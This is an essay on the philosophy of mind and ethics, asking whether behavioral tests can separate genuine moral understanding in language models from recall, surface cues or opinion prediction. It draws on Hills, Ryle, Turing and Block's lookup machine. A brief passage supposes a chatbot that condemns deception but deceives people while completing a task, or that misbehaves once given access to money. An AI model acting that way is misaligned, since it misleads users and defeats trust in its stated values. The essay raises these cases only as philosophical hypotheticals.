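# Can Any Behavioral Test Separate Moral Understanding from Sophisticated Imitation?

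## What moral understanding is, and four things "mere imitation" can mean

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give moral advice to anyone who asks. The philosopher Joshua May told the UAB Reporter (2026) that many ordinary people prefer this advice to a human's, and even to the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Researchers disagree about whether the models understand morality or only reproduce the way people talk about it, and about whether a behavioral test could settle the matter. Such a test uses only what a system says or does in response to its input, not its internals.

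For example, a woman who works in a café tells a chatbot that a friend on her shift has been stealing from the till. The manager suspects a new colleague, who did nothing and may lose her job over it. The woman asks whether she should report her friend. The chatbot advises her to talk to him first, give him until the end of the week to own up and pay the money back, and go to the manager if he doesn't. It adds that friendship is a good reason to give him a warning and a chance to put things right, but it doesn't justify letting someone innocent take the blame.

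The advice and the reasons for it are sound, and if a human friend had given it, most people would say the friend understood the situation. But several quite different processes could have led the chatbot to produce the same paragraph, and some of them would produce bad advice as soon as the details changed. This is why May distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that matter morally.

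### Knowing that an act is wrong and understanding why

In *Moral Testimony*, the philosopher Alison Hills (2013) starts from the fact that a person can know an act is wrong without understanding why. In one of her examples, Mary, who has thought hard about vegetarianism, tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. If Mary is right and Eleanor believes her, Eleanor knows that eating meat is wrong and can repeat the reason. But she has no basis for judging whether it is wrong to eat fish, or animals that lived in better conditions.

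What Eleanor lacks, for Hills, is a set of abilities. Write *p* for a moral claim and *q* for the reason it is true. Someone understands why *p* if she judges that *p*, judges that *q* is why, and in the right circumstances can do six things:

1. follow another person's explanation of why *p*;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. get from *q* to the conclusion that *p*, or that *p* is probable;
4. do the same in a similar but not identical case, getting from *q′* to *p′*;
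5. start from *p* and supply *q* as the explanation;
6. start from *p′* and supply *q′*.

In the café case, *p* might be that the woman should go to the manager if her friend stays silent, and *q* that a colleague will otherwise lose her job for something she didn't do. The chatbot's answer shows the second ability and perhaps the third. It is no evidence about the fourth or the sixth. Testing those requires new cases, such as one where the till is short but nobody is under suspicion, or one where the friend took only the wages that the manager had refused to pay him.

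Hills compares moral understanding to know-how. Like swimming, it comes with practice and usually can't be learned from someone else's description. It also requires truth, since nobody can understand why an act is wrong if it isn't wrong. That makes hard cases difficult to score. In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw (2024) imagines a journalist, Anna, who is leaving for a war zone and must decide whether to tell her parents. She counts their sleepless nights as a reason for silence and the lie she would have to tell as a reason against it. She decides to lie, and Dishaw stipulates that this is the wrong decision. Anna has still seen what matters in her situation, so she has a partial understanding that a test of final verdicts alone would miss.

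A workable definition follows from Hills's list: moral understanding is grasping why an act is right or wrong, well enough to explain it and to judge new cases by the same reasons. Not everyone agrees that understanding requires being able to explain. Paulina Sliwa's *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017) argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. This is a capacity to gain moral knowledge when the relevant evidence is in view, much as color vision is a capacity to gain knowledge of colors. People can exercise it through reasoning, perception, imagination or emotion. On this account, Mary and Eleanor have the same kind of mental state, and Mary just knows much more about what farms do to animals.

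Sliwa has two objections to Hills. The first uses a character called Julie, who is kind and honest and does the right thing in every situation she meets because she responds to the features that make it right. When asked to explain, she shrugs. Sliwa thinks Julie plainly has deep moral understanding and merely lacks the words. The second objection concerns first-hand experience. George Orwell, walking behind a condemned prisoner in Burma, saw the man step aside to avoid a puddle and, without reasoning his way there, grasped for the first time what was wrong with killing him. Sliwa thinks experience gives a richer view of the features that make an act wrong, and that some of them, such as the shame of a survivor of sexual assault, may be impossible to appreciate fully without a similar experience.

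The chatbot is nearly Julie's opposite, because it has all the words and the doubt is about whether it understands. Sliwa's first objection is therefore little help in deciding whether a machine has moral understanding, except as a reminder that fluency and understanding don't always go together. Her second objection is relevant to machines, and it appears below as one of the things people mean by imitation.

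### Why the training invites suspicion

A language model starts out as a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers feed it text, mostly from the internet, split into tokens (short strings of characters, often pieces of words), and adjust the numbers so that the model gets better at predicting each token from the ones before it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the next steps. Developers train the model on examples of following instructions. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people label its outputs by how well they match the behavior the developers want, and further training makes the preferred kind of response more likely. Reasoning models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Moral input can come from sources other than ratings. Anthropic, for example, also trains Claude using a document that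 sets out the values it wants Claude to have and its reasons for them, which it introduces in *Claude’s new constitution*.

Training a model to predict text rewards it for matching what people wrote, and training it on human feedback rewards it for responses people approved of. Neither directly rewards being right about ethics. A model is also an extreme case of learning from testimony, since it learns almost entirely from other people's accounts. If Hills is right, we shouldn't expect reading alone to produce understanding, and the model would also need some equivalent of practice. Sliwa, however, thinks enough testimony can sometimes bring a hearer to understanding, provided the hearer has the concepts to take it in.

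Critics go further and argue that because the training objective is so simple, memorized patterns explain a model's behavior better than genuine cognition does. Keller and Eisenmann reply that this argument rests on misconceptions about optimization and about what cognition requires, and point out that nobody has managed to predict many of the models' abilities from the objective, the data and the architecture. Their reply seems right. An objective sets what a system has to achieve, but there may be many ways to achieve it, some of which involve tracking the facts of a case. However, this shows only that a simple objective doesn't rule out understanding.

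Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, applied Hills's and Sliwa's accounts to language models and concluded that the models fell short on both. Some of the evidence, such as failures at long multiplication and multi-step inference by models from 2023 and 2024, is now out of date. Keller and Eisenmann report that models performed at gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Semler's argument from how models learn doesn't depend on those failures, and it matters for one of the readings below.

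### Four readings of "mere imitation"

People who call a chatbot's moral advice "imitation" may have any of four hypotheses in mind, and each explains the café answer differently.

The simplest is recall, in which the model repeats verdicts and arguments stored from its training. Advice columns must have printed hundreds of letters about friends who steal, and the sensible reply is nearly always to speak to the friend first. If the chatbot relied on recall, it found the closest match and changed the details. Recall is a standing problem for anyone who tests models on published material, because the training data may contain the test items or close variants of them, which researchers call contamination. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) took the scenarios for their first experiment from existing research and warned that the models might already have seen them.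 A system that relied on recall could do well on most of Hills's list but would fail at the fourth and sixth abilities if the case were new enough.

The model may instead be giving a surface-cue response, reacting to words and formats that usually accompany right or wrong rather than to the facts that make an act right or wrong. "Stealing", "innocent" and "lose her job" all push it toward recommending that the woman report the theft. If she had written that her friend "borrows" from the till, the advice might have softened even though the facts were the same. Kilov and colleagues cite 2022 work by Albrecht and colleagues, who flipped language models' moral verdicts by rewording cases without changing their moral content.

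The reverse mistake is to keep the verdict when the facts have changed, and Keller and Eisenmann describe an example from outside ethics. In a standard test of whether someone can track another person's beliefs, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. The psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, missed that the character could now see the popcorn. Such errors are hard to diagnose. Pi and colleagues later found that many of the mistakes on Ullman's altered tests came from gaps in the models' knowledge of the world, and that spelling out what a transparent bag implies removed many of them. A model that gives the wrong moral verdict after a small change may also have missed a fact about the scene.

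Opinion prediction is a more capable kind of imitation, in which the model works out what people would say about the case without assessing the case itself. It takes in the friend, the till and the colleague, estimates that most readers would approve of a warning followed by a report, and gives that answer. Kilov and colleagues compare this to a system that perfectly predicts how people answer arithmetic questions. Such a system would reproduce people's errors, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number larger, so nobody would call it good at arithmetic.

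Semler thinks that training on human ratings leads to just this. She compares ChatGPT to a man who holds back a sexist joke because the women in the room would stop talking to him. He has a reason, but it isn't a moral one, and Semler argues that all of ChatGPT's reasons are of this sort. She considers the objection that children also learn from praise and scolding. She answers that children go on to acquire the ability to reflect on moral principles, and that models trained on patterns and ratings don't appear to. Whether that is still true of newer models has to be settled by looking at what they can do, not by the fact that they learned from ratings.

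Sliwa discusses a human counterpart to the opinion predictor, Sara, who is hopeless at moral judgment but usually acts well because she defers to reliable advisers. Sliwa argues that Sara couldn't pick out good advisers without some moral competence of her own. That argument might not apply to a model, because its developers choose the text and the raters. An opinion predictor could be detected in cases where most people are wrong, but not in the café case, where popular opinion and the right answer coincide.

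Reasoning without feeling is an odder kind of "mere imitation." The model weighs the right considerations and bases its advice on them, but it lacks the concern or the experience that some philosophers think understanding needs. It has never faced dismissal for another person's theft, and it does not care that the colleague might. *The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding* describes the sentimentalist view behind this worry, on which emotions work like perceptions of value. On this view, a liar's guilt presents the lie as wrong, and the liar comes to know that it is wrong through that feeling. A committed sentimentalist could grant that every sentence of the café answer is correct and still deny that the chatbot understands it. Such a system does understand, though, by the definition drawn from Hills. Sliwa's position is somewhere between these two. She allows that an agent with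 impaired emotional responses may compensate by developing its reasoning, but she holds that some wrongs are hard to appreciate fully from outside.

A single model could fit several of these descriptions at once, for example by recalling the famous dilemmas and predicting opinion about the rest. Evidence against one description may not count against the others. A dilemma that nobody has written about is a good test for recall but a poor one for opinion prediction, because people have opinions about new dilemmas too.

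### Consciousness, blame and good conduct

Whether a system understands morality is a different question from whether it is conscious or can deserve blame, though some philosophers think understanding requires consciousness. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes moral competence from moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility, and from moral status, which concerns whether harm to the system itself would matter. Semler divides agency further, allowing that some agents may be able to act wrongly without being fit to bear responsibility for it.

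Understanding also doesn't guarantee good conduct. Dishaw describes a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a badly needed medicine and raise its price. He can explain exactly why this would be wrong, but he does it anyway because he doesn't treat its wrongness as a reason to stop. Dishaw counts this as a failure of understanding as well as motivation, since the manager hasn't grasped what wrongness implies for what he should do. But Dishaw also describes a weak-willed version of the manager who does understand this and concludes that he shouldn't raise the price, but can't resist the money. Similarly, a chatbot that gives flawless moral explanations might still behave badly once someone gave it access to money.

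### Two senses of "separate"

The question of whether a behavioral test can separate understanding from imitation has two readings, because behavior might be related to moral understanding in two ways. Judging well across enough new cases might be what understanding consists in, or it might only be evidence of understanding, as a watermark is good evidence that a banknote is genuine even though what makes it genuine is who printed it. Sliwa takes the second view of skill at giving explanations, which she says can be excellent evidence that a person has moral understanding but isn't what the understanding consists in. Someone who agrees with her can still put a good deal of trust in a well-chosen test.

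## The behaviorist view: reliable moral judgment in new cases is understanding

On the behaviorist view, moral understanding is nothing more than judging well across enough new cases, whatever produces the judgments. So if the chatbot's advice to the café worker is part of a stable pattern of good judgment, the chatbot understands why an innocent colleague shouldn't take the blame.

Supporters and critics of the behaviorist view both tend to conflate three claims. The crudest is that passing a particular test is understanding. A more careful claim is that understanding is a disposition to judge well across all the relevant cases, including the many that nobody will ever test. The most radical is that once a system behaves well enough, the question of whether it really understands has no content.

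The crudest claim, that passing a test is understanding, is wrong because a system can pass by luck or because it saw the answers in training. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle is the main source for the claim about dispositions, and the mathematician Alan Turing for the claim that the question is empty.

### Ryle on skill and luck

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, imagines a parrot that squawks "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has stated premises from which this follows. Nobody would call the parrot logical. Ryle thinks a logical person differs from the parrot in being able to draw other conclusions, spot a fallacy and answer an objection, not in performing a hidden act of reasoning behind the words.

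He treats a soldier's bull's-eye in the same way. To find out whether it was luck or skill, we look at the soldier's next shots, including shots when the wind strengthens or the target moves, and listen to the advice he gives his neighbor. When a drunk chess player makes the one move that wrecks his opponent's plan, the spectators attribute it to luck if most of his other moves break the rules and he can't say what the threat was.

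A disposition can exist without ever showing itself, as unstruck glass can be brittle. Unlike brittleness, which shows itself in only one way, a skill shows itself in indefinitely many, and so does understanding, which Ryle counts as part of knowing how to do something. In the moral case, the disposition would include asking about facts the user left out, withdrawing a verdict when a new fact undercuts it, and objecting to other people's bad arguments. Ryle also requires a readiness to notice and correct one's own lapses, which is why he won't call a well-drilled circus seal intelligent even if it never makes a mistake.

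A disposition this broad rules out most of what people mean by imitation. Recalling answers, responding to surface cues and predicting opinions would each fail in some of the relevant cases. A system that reasoned well without feeling anything would pass, and behaviorists accept that it understands. They must say the same of a system that always correctly predicted what a wise person would conclude. This is less odd than it sounds, because it is hard to see how a system could do that in new cases without identifying the facts a wise person would respond to.

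"Behaviorist" fits Ryle only loosely. Readers commonly credit him with philosophical behaviorism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* notes, but he counts silent arithmetic as an exercise of intelligence just as much as arithmetic on paper.

### Turing's replacement for the question

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaces the question "Can machines think?", which he calls "too meaningless to deserve discussion." Answering it by studying how people use the words would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he finds absurd. He proposes a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

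For Turing, therefore, winning the game doesn't prove that a machine thinks. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, stresses that the game replaces questions about intelligence and isn't a test of it. He also thinks it is a mistake to ask whether language models have passed "the" Turing test, because there are many versions and the judge matters. Someone having a friendly conversation with a system may judge it intelligent when an expert who probed it aggressively would not. The popularity of chatbots' moral advice mostly reflects judgments made in friendly conversation.

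Turing himself describes a more searching version. An examiner asks a poet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet. The poet answers that it wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would scan but nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing says teachers use such oral exams to discover whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion." This is close to Ryle's method with the soldier, and it would suit the café case well. People told Turing that a machine could never "tell right from wrong," among other things, and he remarked that they usually offered no support for such claims.

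Ryle's claim and Turing's are incompatible. If it is meaningless to ask whether a machine understands, "yes" is as bad an answer as "no," but Ryle's account gives the question a meaning and a condition under which the answer is yes. Besides, Turing objected to the vagueness of "think," and moral understanding, as defined by Hills's abilities, is much less vague. A behaviorist does better to follow Ryle and then argue separately that, once the disposition is present, there is nothing further to ask.

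### Dennett on what makes a believer

A critic may doubt that there are any judgments behind a chatbot's text. Dennett (1981) argues in *True believers* that any system really does have beliefs if treating it as rational lets us make many reliable predictions about its behavior. To make these predictions, we work out what the system ought to believe and want in its situation, then expect it to act accordingly. People play against chess computers this way because asking which move is best is far easier than tracing the program.

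He thinks the strategy picks up patterns that are really there, so it is more than a convenient way of talking. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he compares an Earthling, who predicts people's actions from their beliefs and desires, with a Martian, who can chart every physical event but lacks the strategy. The Martian would find the Earthling's success marvelous and inexplicable.

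Suppose we say the café chatbot gave its advice because an innocent person shouldn't take the blame. We would then expect the advice to soften if nobody was under suspicion, and to stay the same if the woman wrote "borrows" instead of "steals." If such predictions keep coming true across many cases, then on Dennett's account the chatbot has that reason. But on the same account, an opinion predictor also has beliefs about what readers will approve of. Dennett's criterion helps the behaviorist only in cases where the two sets of beliefs would lead to different advice.

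### The parity argument

Another line of argument appeals to fairness:

1. We credit other people with moral understanding because of what they say and do.
2. The same evidence should count equally for any candidate, unless there is a relevant difference between them.
3. There is no relevant difference between a person and a machine that judges equally well.
4. So we should credit the machine with moral understanding too.

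Turing made a similar point against a critic who wanted proof that a machine wrote its sonnet because of emotions it felt. He replied that by this standard nobody could know that anyone else thinks, and that in practice we adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks."

The neurobiologist Gilestro argues in *The Mimicry Trap* that people have often broken this rule of fairness. Someone first assumes that a certain kind of being can't have a capacity. When the being does what would count as evidence of that capacity in anyone else, the person calls it imitation to protect the assumption. Any of these steps can be reasonable on its own. The mistake is to hold the assumption so firmly that no evidence could change it.

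Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished neoclassical poetry. In 1772 printers refused her work because they didn't believe an African woman could have written it. Eighteen prominent citizens examined her and attested that the poems were hers. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet." People also discounted her work because of her education, as if she had merely absorbed what was around her. Gilestro sees a parallel in critics who attribute everything a language model does to its training data, although nobody discounts a human expert's knowledge because it came from books.

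The analogy is weaker than it looks because Wheatley's doubters had no good reason to suspect imitation. She was a human being who had learned to write poetry much as other poets do. There is a specific reason to suspect a language model of imitation, since its training rewarded it for matching what people write. Gilestro himself says the parallel is purely structural and that the case against the skeptics has to rest on other grounds.

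One of his animal examples is a better precedent. In an experiment by Loukola and colleagues, bumblebees watched a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. When tested alone, they rolled the nearest ball instead of the more distant one they had seen moved. The experiment could rule out copying because a bee that copied would have chosen a different ball from a bee that had grasped the goal. Counting successes alone couldn't have done this. The result therefore supports carefully designed behavioral tests, but not trusting good performance in general.

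Gilestro also challenges skeptics to name in advance a measurable result that would change their minds and that would also count in favor of a person or an animal. He calls this the concession test. It is a fair demand of anyone who calls all of a chatbot's moral advice imitation. But Gilestro is defending a claim about intelligence, meaning the flexible pursuit of goals in many environments, and he allows that someone could accept it and still deny that the models understand. He also treats behavior as evidence, which is a weaker position than saying that understanding consists of behaving well.

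### Shared biology and history

The obvious reply to the parity argument is that its third premise is false. People have similar brains, and they grow up being hurt, scolded and forgiven. When another person gives the answer I would give, I can reasonably suppose that a similar process led to it, but I can't assume this about a machine.

Ryle answers one version of this objection. A man who has looked inside a single railway signal box can make only a very weak inference about how the levers work in all the others, because he is generalizing from one instance. If I knew about minds only by looking into my own, my inferences about everyone else's would be just as weak. Our confidence that other people understand things must therefore have some other basis, which for Ryle is what they do.

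But the objection can rest on research into human development instead of introspection. Biologists have examined many brains and psychologists have followed many children, and their findings make it likely that two people who talk alike about one case will also judge the next one alike. That inference is less safe for a model, because training on the written record might have taught it what people say about moral cases without teaching it to judge them. Gilestro accepts that a system's construction history is evidence, but he questions how much weight it should keep as other evidence builds up. He imagines the same language model turning up in an alien probe, with its history unknown, and suspects that many people would then rate it more highly.

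The third premise is therefore wrong as stated. A person who answers five hard questions about the café well has shown more than a chatbot that gives the same answers, so the chatbot should face a longer and more varied test. A behaviorist can accept this, because a system's history is evidence about whether it has the disposition but doesn't settle whether understanding is anything more than that disposition.

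### The idleness argument

A more ambitious argument aims to show that there is nothing more for understanding to be:

1. Suppose two systems would give the same judgments and the same reasons in every possible case, but only one of them really understands.
2. Then real understanding makes no difference to anything anyone could observe.
3. We have no reason to believe in something that makes no difference to anything observable.
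4. So we have no reason to think that understanding is more than the disposition the two systems share.

Gilestro gives a formal version based on Ockham's razor, the principle that we shouldn't posit more things than we need. Let *I* be the claim that a system is intelligent in his functional sense, *B* the evidence from its behavior and *M* the evidence about its mechanism. Let *E* be the hidden essence that skeptics say real intelligence requires. If *E* has no observable consequences, the evidence is equally probable with or without it:

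P(*B*, *M* | *I*, *E*) = P(*B*, *M* | *I*, not *E*)

By Bayes' rule, P(*E* | *B*, *M*, *I*) = P(*E* | *I*). The evidence does not change the probability of *E*, so anyone who denies that a machine has *E* is only repeating their initial assumption. Electrons and genes are also unobservable, but the razor does not apply to them, because they lead us to expect particular results.

The argument works against an essence that nobody could ever detect. However, Gilestro's evidence includes *M*, which covers what researchers find when they look inside a system. Most people who think understanding requires the right inner process mean a process that inspection could in principle reveal. Two systems could make the same judgment in every case and still differ in *M*. A person would differ in this way from the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up a stored reply to every possible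 conversation. If observation includes looking inside, the second premise is false.

A behaviorist could reply that such differences are real but irrelevant, since a spring-driven watch and a battery-powered one work differently but both tell the time. That may be right, but it is a claim about what the word "understanding" covers, and Ockham's razor can't establish it. The razor also doesn't refute the sentimentalist view that grasping a wrong involves feeling something. Gilestro sets consciousness aside. Turing thought his own question could be answered without explaining consciousness, but he agreed that there was a mystery about it.

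### The argument from Hills's definition

The behaviorist's best case for that reading of "understanding" comes from Hills's own account of it:

1. Moral understanding consists in a set of abilities: to follow and give explanations, and to move between reasons and conclusions in familiar and new cases.
2. To have an ability is to be disposed to succeed at the task in the right circumstances.
3. A system that reliably judges and explains well in new cases is disposed to succeed at these tasks.
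4. So it has moral understanding.

This argument is the most closely tied to morality of the three, and it doesn't depend on comparisons with poets or bees. Sliwa's rival account gives it some support, since she too treats moral understanding as a capacity.

The weak point is that Hills's list doesn't settle what counts as succeeding. Hills requires a person to draw the conclusion from the reason, and Ryle's parrot only uttered a conclusion right after the premises. A behaviorist will say that the parrot fails because of everything else it can't do, while someone who thinks the process matters will say that it fails because of what caused the utterance.

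The same disagreement arises over May's definition of moral competence as producing the right outputs *because of* the considerations that matter. Behaviorists can take "because" to mean that the output would change if those considerations changed. We often apply this standard to people. We would doubt the café worker's claim that she reported her friend for the sake of the innocent colleague if she would have reported him even if the colleague had not been involved. A tester can check whether an output meets this standard, though a verdict could still change at all the right points for the wrong reasons.

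### Moral functionalism for language models

In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) defends what he calls moral functionalism for language models. Since nobody can trace a model's decision through billions of parameters, he proposes judging models by how reliably they approximate good human conduct. His ten criteria are moral concordance (agreement with widely accepted principles), context sensitivity, normative integrity, metaethical awareness, systemic resilience, trustworthiness, corrigibility, partial transparency, functional autonomy and moral imagination. His running example is a self-driving public bus that has to make moral decisions.

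Brophy assumes that the models have no understanding and argues that they could be fit for use anyway, so despite the name, he isn't a behaviorist about understanding. He answers the objection that simulated ethics is "moral fakery" by saying that he would accept an actor who only portrayed virtue, provided the actor reliably did what a virtuous person would do. He adds that people also often make up their reasons after the fact. He therefore accepts what he calls sound confabulation, an explanation that justifies a decision well even if it doesn't describe how the model reached it.

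A behaviorist could use some of Brophy's criteria to specify the disposition without accepting his assumption that the models don't understand. Moral imagination would be an especially useful criterion. In Brophy's example, a model trained on texts from before the American Civil War ought to approve of Huckleberry Finn helping Jim escape from slavery. An opinion predictor would fail this test because its sources would condemn what Finn did.

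Other criteria serve his purpose better than they serve the behaviorist's. A system could achieve moral concordance by predicting opinion, and corrigibility, the readiness to accept correction, is desirable in a public bus whether or not the bus understands anything. Sound confabulation is also a problem, because if a chatbot's stated reason doesn't fit its verdicts in other cases, a behaviorist has to count the mismatch against its understanding, however good the reason sounds.

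### Finite tests and later failures

Any real test has finitely many cases, while a disposition covers indefinitely many. A system that errs in one case out of a hundred has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 randomly chosen cases without a mistake. Even a perfect score supports a conclusion only about the kinds of cases tested.

This objection refutes the claim that passing a test is understanding, but not the claim about dispositions. Ryle thinks "a modest assemblage of heterogeneous performances" is generally enough to show beyond reasonable doubt that someone can shoot. That seems right for soldiers, because the main alternative to skill is luck, which a few varied shots will rule out. A language model's successes have more possible explanations, including recall, use of surface cues and opinion prediction, and each of these methods fails in different cases. The tests need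 to include the cases where each method would fail, and more cases of one kind won't make up for a missing kind.

Suppose a system passes a long and varied examination, people begin to rely on it, and a year later it tells a café worker to let an innocent colleague take the blame. If it would have given the same bad advice all along whenever a message took a certain form, the behaviorist must conclude that it never had the full disposition to judge reliably, and that people were wrong to credit it with understanding even though it passed. At most it understood a narrower range of cases. On this view, whether a system understands today depends partly on what it would do in situations nobody has tried.

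Developers may also have retrained the system in the meantime, and it lost the disposition. Or something may have interfered on one occasion, as when a sneeze makes a good marksman miss. Turing distinguishes errors of functioning, in which a fault makes a machine depart from its design, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine that is working properly reaches a false result. We have very good reason to stop crediting a system with understanding if it gives a calm, well-argued defense of framing a colleague, but little reason if it only misjudges a case because the input was garbled.

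Behaviorists can't choose among these explanations just to protect their earlier verdict, because each implies different behavior in the future. If interference caused the failure, the system should judge well when it meets the same case again without the interference, and should recognize its earlier advice as bad. If the disposition was never complete, the failure should return in similar cases.

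Failures of conduct are harder to classify. Ryle describes a skater who insists that the ice will bear but keeps to the edge of the pond and calls his children away from the middle. His behavior shows that he has doubts. By the same reasoning, if a system condemns deception in conversation but deceives people when it has a task to complete, we have grounds to doubt that it understood why deception is wrong. Yet Ryle also sees no contradiction in someone failing to practice what he preaches well. A behaviorist therefore has to say in advance whether the disposition that counts as understanding includes acting on moral judgments or only making them well, because a system may do the second without the first.

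## The internalist view: the right inner process is also required

Internalists think that moral understanding requires both good judgments and the right inner process behind them. Two advisers could give the café worker the same advice, and agree in every other case, yet only one might understand why an innocent colleague shouldn't take the blame. Philosophers have argued for this view with examples of an imaginary machine that gives sensible replies without working anything out, and of people who do the right thing for reasons unrelated to its being right.

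### A machine that looks up its moral advice

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, attacks a definition on which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. The behaviorist view of moral understanding has the same form, so his argument carries over to a machine that gives moral advice:

1. Set a limit on the conversation, such as an hour. Nobody can type more than a certain amount in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite.
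2. A huge team of wise and patient people reads every possible conversation and keeps those in which the adviser's side is morally sensible throughout.
3. The team records these conversations on tape.
4. When a user types a first message, A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its next line, B.
5. When the user answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, prints the next line of one of them, and carries on in this way until the hour is up.

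This machine would give the café worker excellent advice. If she added that her friend had only taken wages the manager owed him, it would answer that well too, because the team had read that conversation. It would ask about missing facts and explain its advice when she asked why. Judged by its outputs, it has all six of Hills's abilities. But it never considers the friend, the colleague or the money. It only matches strings of letters. Block says his machine has "the intelligence of a toaster," and here the team did all the moral thinking before she typed anything.

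Block thinks a computer's intelligence can be its own rather than its programmers'. If designers give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, what it works out with them is its own achievement. But when the lookup machine makes a clever pun, a member of the team thought of that exact pun for that conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but is copying each one's moves against the other. We stop admiring his chess when we learn this, although he hasn't played any worse.

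Block thinks the machine fails because its processing is extremely simple, not because it echoes people. In a note, he says it would be just as unintelligent if the same tapes had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no team behind them. His argument therefore gives no support to the complaint that a language model can't understand anything because it learned from human writing. The relevant issue is how much the model does with what it learned.

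Block also draws a narrow conclusion, that at least one kind of process can't produce intelligent behavior. He doesn't think intelligence requires processing information as humans do, and he says it would be chauvinism to deny intelligence to Martians who matched us in conversation but had a very different psychology. He suggests that the missing "richness" may involve applying abstract principles, but admits that he can't say more about what it consists in. An internalist who relies on Block alone can therefore rule out one kind of process as a source of moral understanding, but can't specify what kind is required.

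### Size and compression

Nobody could build this machine. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, there are 27^1000, or about 10^1431, possible strings for a conversation of 1,000 characters (about 200 words). The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, according to the figure used in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026).

Most of those strings are gibberish, but leaving them out doesn't help much. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, assumes that written English carries about one bit of information per character, which still leaves about 2^1000, or 10^301, plausible strings. He calculates that a lookup machine storing one bit in each of the smallest volumes in physical theory could keep up a conversation for about 27 seconds, given that signals must cross its memory in time for it to reply. With a memory one mile in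 radius and a trillion bits in each cubic centimeter, the limit is less than six seconds.

Actual language models are tiny compared with lookup tables that would reproduce their outputs. In *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, the blogger julianrdcosta calculated both sizes for Pythia 12B, a fairly small model. The model takes up about 40 gigabytes, while a table listing its output for every possible input would need around 10^9641 bytes.

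These numbers support a reply to Block. Any machine small enough to exist must produce a great many answers from a small amount of stored material, so it must compress them and compute something to recover them. Suppose the café worker lists what her friend took on each of twenty shifts and asks whether the total is more than the wages he was owed. An adviser that can handle any such list must be able to add.

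Choi turns this idea into a measure. Let *N* be the number of independent outputs a system can produce, meaning outputs that don't help anyone predict one another, and let *C* be the length in bits of a complete description of the system. Its intelligence density is

*I* = log *N* / *C*

A table with *m* entries of *b* bits each has a density of log₂ *m* / (*mb*), which shrinks toward zero as the table grows. A multiplication procedure has a fixed length but can produce more outputs as the numbers get longer, so its density grows without limit. Choi says the procedure knows its domain, while the table has only memorized it.

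Block anticipated the objection about size and roughly estimated 10^1500 strings for an hour's conversation. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible for his argument to work, even if no one could build it. The behaviorist is offering an account of what intelligence is, and that account must also hold for imaginary cases.

Adding a size limit to the definition doesn't help either. Dennett raised this objection with Block, and said he accepted a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block answers that this gives up the behaviorist's position, because it puts a condition on how a system produces its replies. He adds that the condition is hard to state. If the system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some efficient version of his machine might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion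 altogether, people might not qualify, since human brains may also only postpone it.

Both sides are right, but about different questions. If we agree that the lookup machine understands nothing, then Block has refuted the claim that understanding is just a disposition to judge well. The reply about compression concerns what we may infer when a real system judges well. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants that Block's machine is conceivable but argues that a behavioral test can still show, with a tiny chance of error, that a given system isn't one. If a system would answer correctly on fewer than half of all possible inputs, the chance that it gets more than three-quarters right on *k* inputs drawn at random is less than e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 inputs and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. So a good score on a large random sample shows a general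 capacity, and no physically possible lookup table could have that capacity for conversations of any substantial length.

Moral tests rarely meet the conditions of this calculation, because testers don't draw their questions at random from everything a person could ask. They often reuse published dilemmas, and users bring chatbots many of the same troubles. Block suggests that a modest stock of stored conversations plus a bag of tricks might do as well as most people in a Turing test. A similar system might do well on familiar moral questions.

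A system that computes its answers instead of recalling them may still compute the wrong thing. An opinion predictor compresses, and so does a system that reacts to words like "stealing." By Choi's measure, an opinion predictor could know its domain perfectly, but that domain would be what people say about moral cases. Choi also limits the argument to domains where someone can specify the correct outputs, and people often disagree about which outputs are correct in ethics. Good judgment across many new and varied cases is therefore strong evidence against pure recall, but the compression argument doesn't count against the other kinds of imitation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) similarly concludes from recent experiments that these models don't always rely on lookup tables.

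A behaviorist could also deny that Block's machine lacks intelligence. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) considers a program that models a human mind, and a second program that makes it faster by working out all its replies in advance. The result would be a table like Block's. McDermott argues that we should credit this table with whatever mental states we would credit to the original program, because the table is only an optimized version of that program.

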